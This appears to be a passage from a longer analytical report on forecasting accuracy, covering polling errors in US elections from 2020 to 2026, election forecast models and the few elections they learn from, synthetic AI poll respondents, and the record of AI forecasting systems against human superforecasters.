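Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination can be checked against the number of doses given, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with this count. In May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000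 responses every two weeks, overestimated it by 14 points. A survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week, but its estimates were reliable.

The Facebook survey's 17-point error is what one would expect from a random sample of fewer than nine people. The survey was not weighted by education or race, which helps explain the error. But the Census Bureau weighted its survey by both and still missed by 14 points, so weighting did not make up for the differences between people who answered and people who did not. Ipsos recruited its panel at random and gave internet access to members who lacked it.

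### Polling errors from 2020 to 2026

A panel appointed by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, collected more than 2,800 public polls of the 2020 American elections for *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* (Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, 2021). Polls from the last two weeks misstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump by an average of 4.5 points nationally, the largest error in 40 years, and by 5.1 points in the states. Nearly all of the error overstated his lead.

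The 2020 error was also about the same in the last two weeks, the last week and the last three days before the election, and phone and online polls leaned the same way. Clinton and colleagues ruled out several explanations, including late deciders, Trump supporters lying about their choice, and a failure to weight by education. They concluded that refusals caused at least part of the error. Republicans who distrusted polls may have been the least likely to answer and the most likely to vote for Trump. If so, interviewing the right number of Republicans would not have removed the error. Nobody could check this without knowing how the people who refused voted.

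Many pollsters responded by weighting their samples on how people said they had voted in the previous election. According to AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), 611 late polls for all offices in 2024 missed the lead by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.3 in 2020. They still overstated the Democrats' lead by 2.7 points. The polls agreed closely with one another, probably because political weighting had made their samples more alike. AAPOR found no evidence that pollsters had adjusted their results to match competitors'. A newer study of 6,375 polls in 318 Senate elections from 1990 to 2022 also finds that errors have tended to become smaller but more uniform. Averaging helps less when polls make the same errors, so averages get only part of the accuracy that single polls have gained.

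The polling error changed direction in 2025, when polls underestimated Democrats. In the race for governor of New Jersey, the final polling average put the Democrat, Mikie Sherrill, 3.3 points ahead, and she won by about 14 in the final count. In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger led by 10.2 points and won by about 15. Draeger (2025), in *How Polls Undercounted Democratic Support on Tuesday*, notes that no October poll in New Jersey put Sherrill more than 7 points ahead, so no choice or combination of those polls would have predicted her margin. He suspects that voters moved in the last days, as a government shutdown began to cut off benefits and pay. If so, most of the pollsters did their interviews before the shift happened, when no poll could have measured it.

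A late shift is less plausible for the November 2026 midterms, which polls missed in the same direction. The final average of national polls put Democrats 8.9 points ahead in the House vote (Rothschild, Axios, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*, 2026). With more than 116 million votes counted, they led by 13.5 points (Political Wire, *Democrats Beat Republicans by 13.5% in House Vote*, 2026). In House, Senate and governors' races with at least 95 percent of votes counted, Democrats beat their polling averages by 3.5 points on average, according to Morris (2026) in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*. The typical miss since 1998, in either direction, was 2.8 points. Democrats did better than the polls in 18 of 22 Senate races, by almost 10 points in Georgia and about 9 in Texas and North Carolina.

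In most of these races the candidate ahead in the polls still won, but in two the leader lost. *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) lists the races for governor of Texas and senator for South Carolina, where Republicans led the polling averages by 2.3 and 2.6 points and Democrats won. An error shared by many close races can change the result in several of them at once. Eighteen days before the vote, Morris (2026) calculated in *The Senate is one ordinary polling miss from a blowout* that a typical national miss, together with some variation between states, could leave Democrats with 47 to 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Democrats ended up with 56, the top of that range.

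### Did the repairs cause the next error?

Nearly 70 percent of national polls in 2024 used some kind of political weighting, and Rothschild asks whether this correction for past errors contributed to the new one. It could have done so if people misremember how they voted. Nuttycombe and Foley (2026), in *Total Recall Bias*, argue that some people who voted for Trump in 2024 and have since turned against him no longer say they voted for him.

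Suppose a poll reaches 500 Trump voters and 500 Harris voters, which is the right mix. Ten of the Trump voters now back the Democrats and say they voted for Harris. Of the other 490, 90 percent back the Republicans, as do 15 of the Harris voters. Everyone else backs the Democrats, whose true lead is 8.8 points. But the pollster sees 490 people who say they voted for Trump and 510 who say they voted for Harris, weights each group to 500, and reports a lead of 7.1 points. These figures are invented, but the 1.7-point gap is in line with Nuttycombe and Foley's estimate that the effect shifts a typical poll by 1 to 2 points. A shift of that size would account for less than half of the 2026 miss.

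Morris attributes most of the miss to predictions of who would vote. His newsletter's own poll put Democrats 12 points ahead just before the election. Among respondents who said they would definitely vote, Democrats led by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the result. Those respondents had chosen Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost the same margin as among people who actually voted in 2026. So the poll seems to have reached the right people but given some of them too little weight in its turnout model. Turnout models that relied most on past voting records appear to have had the largest errors. Morris acknowledges that his test would not detect whether Trump voters who had switched sides were less willing to answer.

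In *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Pew Research Center), Keeter (2026) found that polls got the direction of the election right but generally understated the Democrats' advantage. According to *Early 2026 election analysis finds polls understated Democratic margins* (2026), Pew thought it was too early to say why.

If Morris is right, the polling errors of 2024 and 2026 had the same cause. AAPOR found that most pollsters in 2024 had assumed an electorate much like that of 2020. Turnout then rose in places that had backed Trump and fell in places that had backed Biden, so the polls were too favourable to Democrats. In 2026, the same reliance on the previous electorate would have made polls too favourable to Republicans.

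### Does one election's bias predict the next?

If the shared bias carried over from one election to the next, forecasters could measure and subtract it. The table shows the results of trying this with AAPOR's figures for 2016 to 2024 and Morris's for 2026. A lean of "D 3.1" means polls overstated the Democrats' lead by 3.1 points, and "R" means they overstated the Republicans'.

| Election | Lean of the polls | After subtracting the previous election's lean | After subtracting the lean from four years earlier |
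|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | D 3.1 | | |
| 2018 | D 0.1 | R 3.0 | |
| 2020 | D 4.6 | D 4.5 | D 1.5 |
| 2022 | R 0.6 | R 5.2 | R 0.7 |
| 2024 | D 2.7 | D 3.3 | R 1.9 |
| 2026 | R 3.5 | R 6.2 | R 2.9 |

Subtracting the last election's lean from the polls would have increased their lean in every election but one, and would have made little difference in 2020. From 2018 to 2026, it would have raised the average lean from 2.3 to 4.4 points.

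Comparing presidential years with each other and midterms with each other looks better, and would have cut the average lean from 2.9 to 1.8 points between 2020 and 2026. But this pattern comes from four elections and was found after the fact, and Trump was on the ballot in all three of the presidential years. Shortly before the midterms, Morris and Marriner (2026) published a tool in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* that let readers apply either pattern to each Senate race. In 2026, polls leaned in the direction the midterm pattern indicated, but by much more. AAPOR notes that polls have rarely erred in the same direction for more than a couple of presidential elections in a row, and that since the 1930s they have underestimated each party about equally often.

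Picking the best pollsters is another way to escape the shared bias. In six close Senate races in 2026, the average error in the lead ranged from 2.10 points for the New York Times and Siena to 7.15 for Emerson, according to *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (Stevenson, 2026). But six races on one night provide much less evidence than six independent tests. A pollster that always leaned 4 points towards Democrats would have looked excellent in all six races and poor in 2024. AtlasIntel is more likely to have lasting skill, since it stood out for its accuracy in both years, when the polls as a whole leaned in opposite directions. AAPOR found that most choices of method had little relationship to accuracy in 2024.

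A forecaster who has only the polls can do little to reduce the bias they share, because its size is fairly stable and its direction isn't known in advance. Accurate voting histories and better turnout forecasts would add information that another thousand interviews would not. AAPOR points out that a pollster who knew who would turn out in 2024 and how each of them had voted in 2020 could have predicted the result almost perfectly, because most people voted the same way both times.

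### Polls answered by AI stand-ins

Language models can produce more answers cheaply. Researchers write short profiles of imaginary voters, with details such as age, home state and education, and ask the model how each would vote. This adds information only if the model's answers reflect something about voters that polls miss.

Early successes in simulating voters are hard to interpret. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), simulated Czech voters came about as close to the 2021 election result as the main polling agencies did, but the models may have read about that result during training.

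*Polling Without People* (Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues, 2026) simulated voters in the 2026 midterms before the results existed, giving them life stories, memories of recent events and, in some cases, news to read. The simulation put the Democrats' lead in the House vote at 18.7 points, about 5 too high, while the polling average was nearly 5 too low. An average of the two would have been almost exactly right, but this is only one election, and the errors happened to have opposite signs.

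Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) describes a larger test in 14 Senate races. For each state, the researchers drew 1,000 profiles from a table adjusted to match the 2024 result, and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol estimated how each person would vote. They fixed the forecasts five weeks before the election and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

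| Forecast of the lead, five weeks ahead | RMSE, points | Average lean towards Republicans | Winners picked, of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stand-ins | 8.3 | 5.7 | 9 |
| Polling averages | 6.4 | 3.8 | 10 |

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a financial interest in this result, and it used preliminary election returns. The simulated respondents usually got the direction of differences between groups right but made them too small. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports the opposite error in a Pew experiment, where simulated respondents exaggerated the differences. The errors seem to depend on the model and how researchers question it.

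A source that is worse than polls could still improve an average if its errors differed from theirs. In Verasight's figures, after removing the average lean, the errors have a scatter between races of about 6.0 points for the stand-ins and 5.1 for the polls. If the two scatters were unrelated, a rough estimate is that an equal mixture of stand-ins and polls would have a scatter of 4.0 points, a lean of about 4.8 and an RMSE of 6.2, compared with 6.4 for polls alone. Even that small gain is optimistic, because the stand-ins and many of the polls had been adjusted to match the same 2024 vote.

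## Elections: models built on a few past contests

An election forecast model estimates each candidate's chance of winning from polls, how the state or district voted last time, who is running and what well-connected analysts think of the race. Forecasters have to learn from past elections how much to trust each source, but there have been few past elections.

### From polls to a win probability

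FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, published an unusually detailed account of how it forecast the 2026 US House and Senate elections. Its model, designed by the journalist G. Elliott Morris, makes three separate forecasts of each race and then combines them.

The first forecast uses polls and gives older ones less weight. A poll loses half its weight in about three weeks early in the campaign, and in under five days near the end. FiftyPlusOne also corrects for each pollster's habitual lean, subtracting roughly n/(n + 5) of the measured lean for a firm with n polls. If a firm's results are 3 points more favorable to Democrats than its rivals', the correction is 1.5 points after five polls and 2.7 after fifty. The correction cannot remove a bias that all pollsters share, because it compares pollsters only with one another.

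Most House districts have no public polls. For these, FiftyPlusOne uses the national polls, the district's vote in the last presidential election and whether an incumbent is running to estimate what a poll would find. It then adds the usual shift against the president's party before a midterm. In late July 2026, this added 1.7 points for the Democrats.

The second forecast ignores polls and uses "fundamentals", which are facts known before anyone is surveyed. FiftyPlusOne uses five: the seat's usual party lean, incumbency, the candidates' experience in elected office, their fundraising and the incumbent's past results. Party lean accounts for most of the forecast. Presidential forecasters often add national conditions. The Economist's 2020 model, which Gelman helped to build, used economic statistics and the president's approval rating (Gelman 2021, *Failure and Success in Political Polling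 and Election Forecasting*).

The third forecast uses ratings from three groups of analysts, who place every race on a scale from safe Democratic to safe Republican. These analysts often see private polls. FiftyPlusOne converts each rating into an expected margin using the results of similarly rated races since 1998.

FiftyPlusOne then averages the three forecasts, giving more weight to those with smaller expected errors. In the simplest version, each forecast's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its squared error. Suppose polls put a candidate 4 points ahead with a typical error of 4 points, and fundamentals put her 2 points behind with a typical error of 6. The polls get 69 percent of the weight, and the average puts her about 2 points ahead. If the two errors are independent, the average has a typical error of 3.3 points, and her chance of winning is about 74 percent.

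To forecast control of the House or Senate, FiftyPlusOne simulates the election 40,000 times. Each simulation draws one national error and applies it to every race. It then adds separate errors for the chamber, the region, the state, groups of similar districts and the individual race. The Democrats' forecast chance of a House majority is the share of simulations in which they win at least 218 seats.

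Errors shared across races make it much more likely that a leading party loses most of them. Suppose a party leads by 3 points in each of ten races, and the typical error is 5 points. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wins two races or fewer is below 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten races share an error that is typically 4 points, and each race also has its own error of typically 3 points. The typical total error in each race is still 5 points, because squared errors add, but the chance of winning two or fewer rises to about 12 percent. The party wins about seven races on average in both cases.

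### What each input adds, and when

Four months before an election, FiftyPlusOne gives fundamentals the most weight in both its House and Senate forecasts. By election day, a typical House forecast is about half polls, 40 percent fundamentals and 10 percent ratings. Senate forecasts give polls more weight because pollsters survey those races far more often.

Early polls deserve less weight because opinion can still change. According to the blog post *whats gonna happen between now and november 5* (2024), presidential polls moved about 3 points in the last 70 days of the campaign in 1988 and about 9 points over the same period in 1976. In FiftyPlusOne's model, the allowance for such changes grows with the square root of the days remaining.

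Analysts' ratings tend to lag behind the national mood. In the last five midterms, races rated as toss-ups 180 days ahead ended, on average, about 5 points in favour of the party out of power. Correcting for such patterns changes the forecast. Morris and Marriner (2026), in *The final polls and race ratings show a late shift toward Democrats*, converted the final 2026 ratings into chances of a Senate majority. Treating a toss-up as 50–50 and a leaning race as 75–25 gave Democrats a 62 percent chance. Using each label's actual record in the midterms from 2010 to 2022 gave them 76 percent, though that record covers only four elections.

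In US presidential races, polls have added little to forecasts based on fundamentals. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024), in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, compared forecasts of the two-party vote from 2008 to 2020. The average fundamentals forecast, made weeks or months ahead, missed by 1.0 points on average, while forecasts that used polls up to the last days missed by 0.9. The poll-based forecasts were more accurate in 2008 and 2012 but less accurate in 2016 and 2020.

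### Tests on past elections and on 2026

To test its method, FiftyPlusOne reran it on past elections, using only the information available at the time. In 2,129 House and Senate forecasts, the favourite lost 83 times, and in all but eight of those races the favourite's forecast chance was below 65 percent. The Brier score was 0.029 for the House and 0.049 for the Senate, but much simpler forecasts would also score well because most seats are safe for one party. The late-July forecasts were slightly too cautious, since candidates with a 75 percent chance won about 82 percent of the time.

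A model's success on past elections is weaker evidence than a good forecast of a future one, because its designers already knew the past results and could adjust the model to fit them. FiftyPlusOne acknowledges that only future elections can prove its method.

In 2026, FiftyPlusOne gave Democrats a 98 percent chance of winning the House (99 in some posts) and a 79 percent chance of winning the Senate. They won both, but its median forecasts of 53 Senate seats and about 240 House seats (Morris, *Democrats win U.S. House, Senate in biggest incumbent-party defeat since Watergate*, 2026) were too low. Democrats won 56 Senate seats, and at least 258 House seats (PBS News, *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats*, 2026). One would expect both forecasts to miss in the same direction when a shared error affects every race.

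*FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), written by FiftyPlusOne's founder, scores its forecast against its rivals. Democrats' chances of winning the House ranged from 84 percent at Decision Desk HQ to 98 percent at FiftyPlusOne, and their chances of winning the Senate ranged from 50 percent at the Economist to 82 percent at Silver Bulletin. Democrats won both chambers, so the forecaster that gave them the highest chance scored best in each, and a forecast of 100 percent would have beaten everyone. Morris also notes that FiftyPlusOne's forecasts of who would control each chamber beat those of the prediction market Kalshi on all 95 days from August 1. All 95 comparisons were scored against the same election result, so they are hardly better evidence than one.

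The Senate result is only weak evidence that 79 percent was a better forecast than 50. If the two figures seemed equally likely beforehand to be the true chance of a Democratic win, the Democrats' victory raises the probability that 79 was correct only to 79/(79 + 50), or 61 percent.

Comparisons of individual races use more outcomes. Morris (2026) reports in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* that the Times scored FiftyPlusOne as the most accurate over the whole campaign, although prediction markets did better in the final days. The Times suggested that the forecasts and polls had become stale by then, according to Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026). Morris's own comparison on six measures had put FiftyPlusOne second, behind Silver Bulletin.

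### A hundred thousand rows from ten elections

FiftyPlusOne estimates the size of its errors from about 100,000 past forecasts, which cover ten elections with roughly 470 races in each and 22 weekly forecasts per race. The weekly forecasts of one race share an outcome, and all the races in one year share a national error, so FiftyPlusOne has observed only about ten national errors. Because that is so few, it allows for larger surprises than a bell curve would.

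Grimmer and colleagues show how little extra races help. Suppose a forecaster has the same chance of calling each state correctly, and the correlation between being right in any two states in the same year is ρ. After T elections in N states, the variance of the forecaster's measured accuracy is

σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T,

where σ² is the variance for a single call. Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which only more elections can reduce. It follows that N states in one election are worth N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent calls. If ρ is 0.2 (an invented value), the 50 states and the District of Columbia are worth 4.6 independent calls, and no number of states or counties could be worth more than 5.

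### How many variables the record can support

Every variable in a model has a weight that forecasters must estimate from past elections. With few elections, even a variable unrelated to the vote will appear to explain some of the results. Suppose forecasters fit an ordinary regression with k such variables to the 20 presidential elections from 1948 to 2024. On average, the variables will account for k/19 of the variation in past results, but they will multiply the RMSE for the next election by √(18/(18 − k)), compared with predicting the average past result.

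| Meaningless variables | Past variation "explained" | Increase in error at the next election |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 percent | 6 percent |
| 5 | 26 percent | 18 percent |
| 10 | 53 percent | 50 percent |
| 15 | 79 percent | 145 percent |

Even a relevant variable can make forecasts worse if its effect is weak. By the same arithmetic, a third variable improves the forecast only if it removes more than a sixteenth of the remaining variance, and an eleventh variable only if it removes more than an eighth. So twenty elections can support a few strong variables. Searching for them adds to the risk, because if forecasters try 100 meaningless variables one at a time, about five will pass the usual test of statistical significance.

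The hundreds of congressional races in each election help estimate the effect of incumbency, because incumbents run in some districts and not in others. They don't help with the state of the economy or the president's approval rating, which have only one national value per election.

The relationship between a predictor and the vote can also change. FiftyPlusOne tried using special elections, which fill vacant seats between regular elections, to gauge the national mood. They were a useful predictor only until 2018, probably because the people who vote in them had become a different group from those who vote in November. Grimmer and colleagues argue more generally that even millions of facts about voters would not help much, because elections differ greatly from one another and there are too few to learn how those facts relate to votes.

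### Telling two forecasters apart

The same shortage makes it hard to know which forecaster is better. If Ann and Ben from the football example forecast presidential elections, Ann correctly gives each favourite a 70 percent chance and Ben gives 60. Ann's Brier score is better by 0.07 when the favourite wins, and Ben's is better by 0.13 when the favourite loses, so Ann has the better average score only if favourites have won more than 65 percent of the elections so far.

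Ann has a 70 percent chance of being ahead after one election. After ten elections, or forty years, she is ahead only if favourites have won at least seven, and the chance of that is slightly lower, at 65 percent. Her chance of being ahead reaches 95 percent only after about 230 elections, or more than 900 years.

Grimmer and colleagues did similar calculations assuming a true chance of 89 percent, FiveThirtyEight's final figure for Joe Biden in 2020. They asked how long a forecaster who always gave the correct 89 percent would need to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than a rival's.

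| Rival always says | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 28 years |
| 65 percent | 72 years |
| 75 percent | 204 years |
| 80 percent | 492 years |
| 85 percent | 2,588 years |

They also judged forecasters by correct calls alone. FiveThirtyEight had called three of the last four presidential elections correctly. A forecaster who is right three times out of four would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95 percent chance of calling more winners than someone guessing at random. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that elections are independent and that politics and polling don't change.

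### Do other races solve the problem?

Forecasters can reply that each election year has hundreds of races. *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts* (2024) combines monthly forecasts of presidential, Senate and governors' races from 2004 to 2022. State and congressional results do help. Grimmer and colleagues simulated thousands of years of presidential elections, treating FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth. When they scored forecasts state by state, they could distinguish the true model from four rival forecasts after 14 to 22 elections, or 56 to 88 years. Comparing forecasts of only the national winner took much longer.

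Races on the same night are not separate tests. The Cook Political Report, which rates races, listed six Senate races as toss-ups in 2026, and Democrats won all six, as Stevenson notes. If the races had been independent coin flips, the chance of that would have been 1 in 64. The result is much less surprising if one national error moved all six. Scores for hundreds of races can show whether a forecaster separates safe seats from close ones, but they provide little evidence about the size of the national error, which often decides who controls Congress or wins the presidency.

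Grimmer and colleagues add that skill in forecasting one kind of election may not carry over to another. Even within a presidential election, one forecaster can score better than another on average across all states and still be worse at predicting the winner, because a few close states decide the outcome.

### Right about the winner, wrong about the margin

On the eve of the 2020 election, the Economist's model gave Biden a 97 percent chance of winning. It forecast that he would get about 54 percent of the two-party vote, and he got 52. In Michigan and Wisconsin, it also forecast 54 percent, and he got 51. He won, but several states were close.

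The 97 percent was the chance that Biden's vote share would be high enough to win, which could be less than the forecast 54 percent. Gelman reports that the model's range for Biden's national share was 51.5 to 57.3 percent. If that was a 95 percent range, the typical error was about 1.5 points, and a 97 percent chance of winning implies that he needed about 51.6 percent. That is close to the 52 percent that Gelman estimates Hillary Clinton would have needed to win in 2016. So Biden could have fallen 2 points short of the forecast and still won narrowly, but he would probably have lost if he had fallen 3 points short.

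One win can't show whether 97 percent was the right figure. For months, betting markets had given Biden a 60 to 70 percent chance and poll-based models 80 or 90, and his victory is consistent with all of these. The size of the error is more informative. The Economist's model allowed for polling errors of up to about 3 points in either direction, but Gelman writes that the 2-point national error was at the high end of what the modelers expected. If errors of that size are more common than the model assumed, Biden's true chance was lower than 97 percent.

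The 2026 House forecasts also got the winner right and the margin wrong, but missed in the other direction. According to *US midterms 2026* (Fisher 2026), Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take half the seats, and late polls had them about 9 points ahead. They would have lost only if the polls had overstated their lead by at least 5 points. If polls typically miss by about 3 points, as in recent elections, the chance of that is about 5 percent. The polls instead understated the lead by almost 5 points, so Democrats won more seats than forecast.

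After 2020, Gelman wished that the Economist had published its forecast as a function of the polling error, so that readers could see how much the result depended on the polls. Morris did something similar for the Senate in 2026, as quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), projecting that Democrats would win 54 seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and 50 if they missed as they had in recent presidential years. Democrats won 56 seats, more than in either case.

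## AI forecasters: their record and what more information added

An election model can forecast only elections, because it is fit to past ones. Forecasters built on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, can take questions on almost any subject, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter or whether the United States will attack Iran. They use general knowledge from their training and news they look up that day. In 2024 and 2025 they were generally less accurate than the best human forecasters, but in 2026 they roughly caught up on questions whose outcomes are known within a few months. Some of that improvement came from more information and some from better use of it. Experiments that change one component at a time help separate the two.

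### How an AI forecaster works

Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, enters simple AI forecasters, or bots, in its own tournaments and publishes their instructions. A news service searches for recent articles, and the language model receives a summary of them along with the question, the rules for deciding the outcome and the date. Under the instructions, the model must write down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one scenario that leads to a no and one that leads to a yes. It must also take into account that the world usually changes slowly, and end with a probability. The program runs the model five times and combines the answers into one forecast.

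Developers call the extra steps they build around a model scaffolding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) describes one of the most accurate systems, from the startup Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries, and discards old or irrelevant results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast.

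Another company, Mantic, separates research from prediction, as it explains in Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026). Search agents write a research summary, and a second model uses it to lay out scenarios and estimate when the event would happen in each. If the question is whether two countries will sign a ceasefire by June, the model might give a 20 percent weight to a scenario in which talks are nearly finished and a deal has a 90 percent chance, and an 80 percent weight to a stalemate in which a deal has a 5 percent chance. The forecast is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 22 percent.

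Some systems then correct for habitual over- or underconfidence with a method called Platt scaling:

corrected odds = c × (original odds)^b,

where developers choose b and c to fit past forecasts and their outcomes. If b is 1.3 and c is 1, a forecast of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) becomes 86 percent. A b above 1 suits a forecaster who is too cautious, and a b below 1 suits one who is too confident.

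In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the startup FutureSearch whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system put the chance at 7 percent, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. A rival system from Preseen put it at 8.8 percent. A human superforecaster, someone with a top accuracy record in forecasting tournaments, said 5 to 10 percent. Their agreement does not show that any of them is right, since all three probably relied on similar evidence.

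### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test that regularly gives AI systems new questions about future events. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from records such as economic statistics, share prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are market questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

Superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and AI systems now answer different ones, so the institute adjusts the Brier scores for the estimated difficulty of each set. In October 2025 the best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, compared with 0.081 for the superforecasters.

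By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The institute tested whether the leading systems were less accurate than the superforecasters' median forecast. The p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large if the two were equally accurate, was 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test therefore did not detect a difference, but this does not show that none exists. Cassi was also the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On an early ranking based only on dataset questions, 17 AI submissions were ahead of the superforecasters.

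### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs a new comparison between bots and humans in most seasons of FutureEval, its series of tournaments for bots. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records, answer about a third of the questions, and the bots cannot see their forecasts. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their scores on the remaining questions, so luck on the shared questions does not affect which bots make the team. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

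On such questions, the head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bots' probability for what happened / professionals' probability for what happened).

A negative score means the professionals did better. The last column of the table illustrates each average score with the probability the bots would have given to an outcome the professionals put at 70 percent.

| Season | Bots' average score | Clear win for professionals? | Bots' equivalent of 70 percent |
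|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5 percent |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0 percent |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6 percent |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes | 57.3 percent |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1 percent |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8 percent |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, so the data give little evidence that either side is better. The change since spring could also easily be due to chance. Both results are fragile because a logarithmic score penalises confident mistakes heavily. If the bots gave 1 percent to something that happened and the professionals gave 10, the bots would fall 230 points behind on that question. Over the 99 shared questions in spring, that mistake would have moved the average by 2.3 points, almost twice the gap between the teams.

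The improvement since 2025 is much larger than the likely effect of luck, and it also shows in individual rankings. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest with about fifty questions a season. Humans took the first two places in spring 2026, and Preseen's bot came third. During the summer contest, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a bot winning at 15 percent. AI systems finished first and second that September, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's October 2026 report *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

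A single Cup is weaker evidence than FutureEval, because luck strongly affects a ranking based on fifty questions. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the humans and two of the bots from spring's top ten were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had dropped to 40th. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that bots held five of the top ten places by 20 August. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

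### What raised the scores

Rankings compare whole systems that differ in many ways. The experiments below each changed mainly one thing.

| Change | Measured effect | Error it reduced |
|---|---|---|
| Search for news | Brier score about 0.10 instead of 0.36 | Both |
| Another search service, same model | No consistent difference | Neither |
| Average the best 2 to 10 bots, instead of using the best one | FutureEval score about −2 instead of −4.5 | Mostly estimation error |
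| Platt scaling | Brier score lower by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions | Estimation error |
| Train on resolved questions, with the research fixed | 45.8 instead of 38.6 on a scale where always saying 50 percent scores 0 | Estimation error |
| Newer model, same instructions | About 0.9 Metaculus points a month | Both |

The finding about search comes from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on a system that searches repeatedly and has several copies of a model forecast independently. The test covered 64 live market questions in August 2025. Removing search multiplied the Brier score by 3.6, according to a Metaculus review of the field. The resulting score, about 0.36, is worse than the 0.25 for always forecasting 50 percent, so at least 0.11 of it was estimation error, and the forecasts made without news were overconfident as well as uninformed.

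After that first large gain, more or different searching helped less. In the same system, searching in several rounds, with each query building on earlier results, beat a single search. But Metaculus compared search services over three seasons and found that none had a lasting advantage. In another of its tests, eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search setups scored about the same. A likely reason is that the services find much of the same news.

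In a survey of 39 bot makers, bots with more research sources tended to score higher, which seems to conflict with the evidence above. But the winners also ran their models about 28 times per question, compared with 7 for the rest, so the survey cannot show which practice helped.

Forecasts also depend on how recent the information is. On a benchmark called Daily Oracle, models became worse at answering questions about events further beyond the end of their training data. Over four years, performance fell by 21.5 percent on true-or-false questions and 11.3 percent on multiple-choice ones. Giving the models relevant articles reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. A search finds facts about the question, but training data also supply background that nobody thinks to search for.

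Averaging has the same limits for bots as for polls. In spring 2026, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. Larger teams did worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Beyond a certain size, each bot added to a team was a weaker forecaster, and the median of hundreds of bots mostly reflects the typical bot's forecast.

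Combining models helps more when they make different mistakes. Mantic found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar predictions that mixing them added little. The best mixture of five forecasts had one each from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4, and two from a smaller model that Mantic had trained itself. Grok 4 and the trained model were the hardest to replace, because they were accurate and tended to make different mistakes from the others. Asking one model to play several characters doesn't provide this variety of errors, and in two small tests Metaculus found little or no improvement from it.

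To compare base models, Metaculus gave 65 bots the same instructions. In spring 2026, the best bot used GPT-5.1 and scored 11.3, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6, and OpenAI's older o3 scored 8.5. These differences are too small to rank individual models, but scores have clearly risen over longer periods, by about 0.9 points a month. Newer models usually have more recent training data as well as better reasoning, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from extra information.

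In the first four tournaments, the choice of model mattered most, and simple bots with the best models finished in the top five. By late 2025, almost all the bot makers surveyed used a top model, and scaffolding began to matter more. That autumn, the five best scaffolded bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's plain bots reached the top ten. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters.

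### Access to market prices

On some questions an AI forecaster can see a market price, which already combines the judgement of many traders. This extra information can raise the forecaster's score even if the model contributes nothing. When the Forecasting Research Institute showed GPT-4.5 the prices for ForecastBench's market questions, the model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

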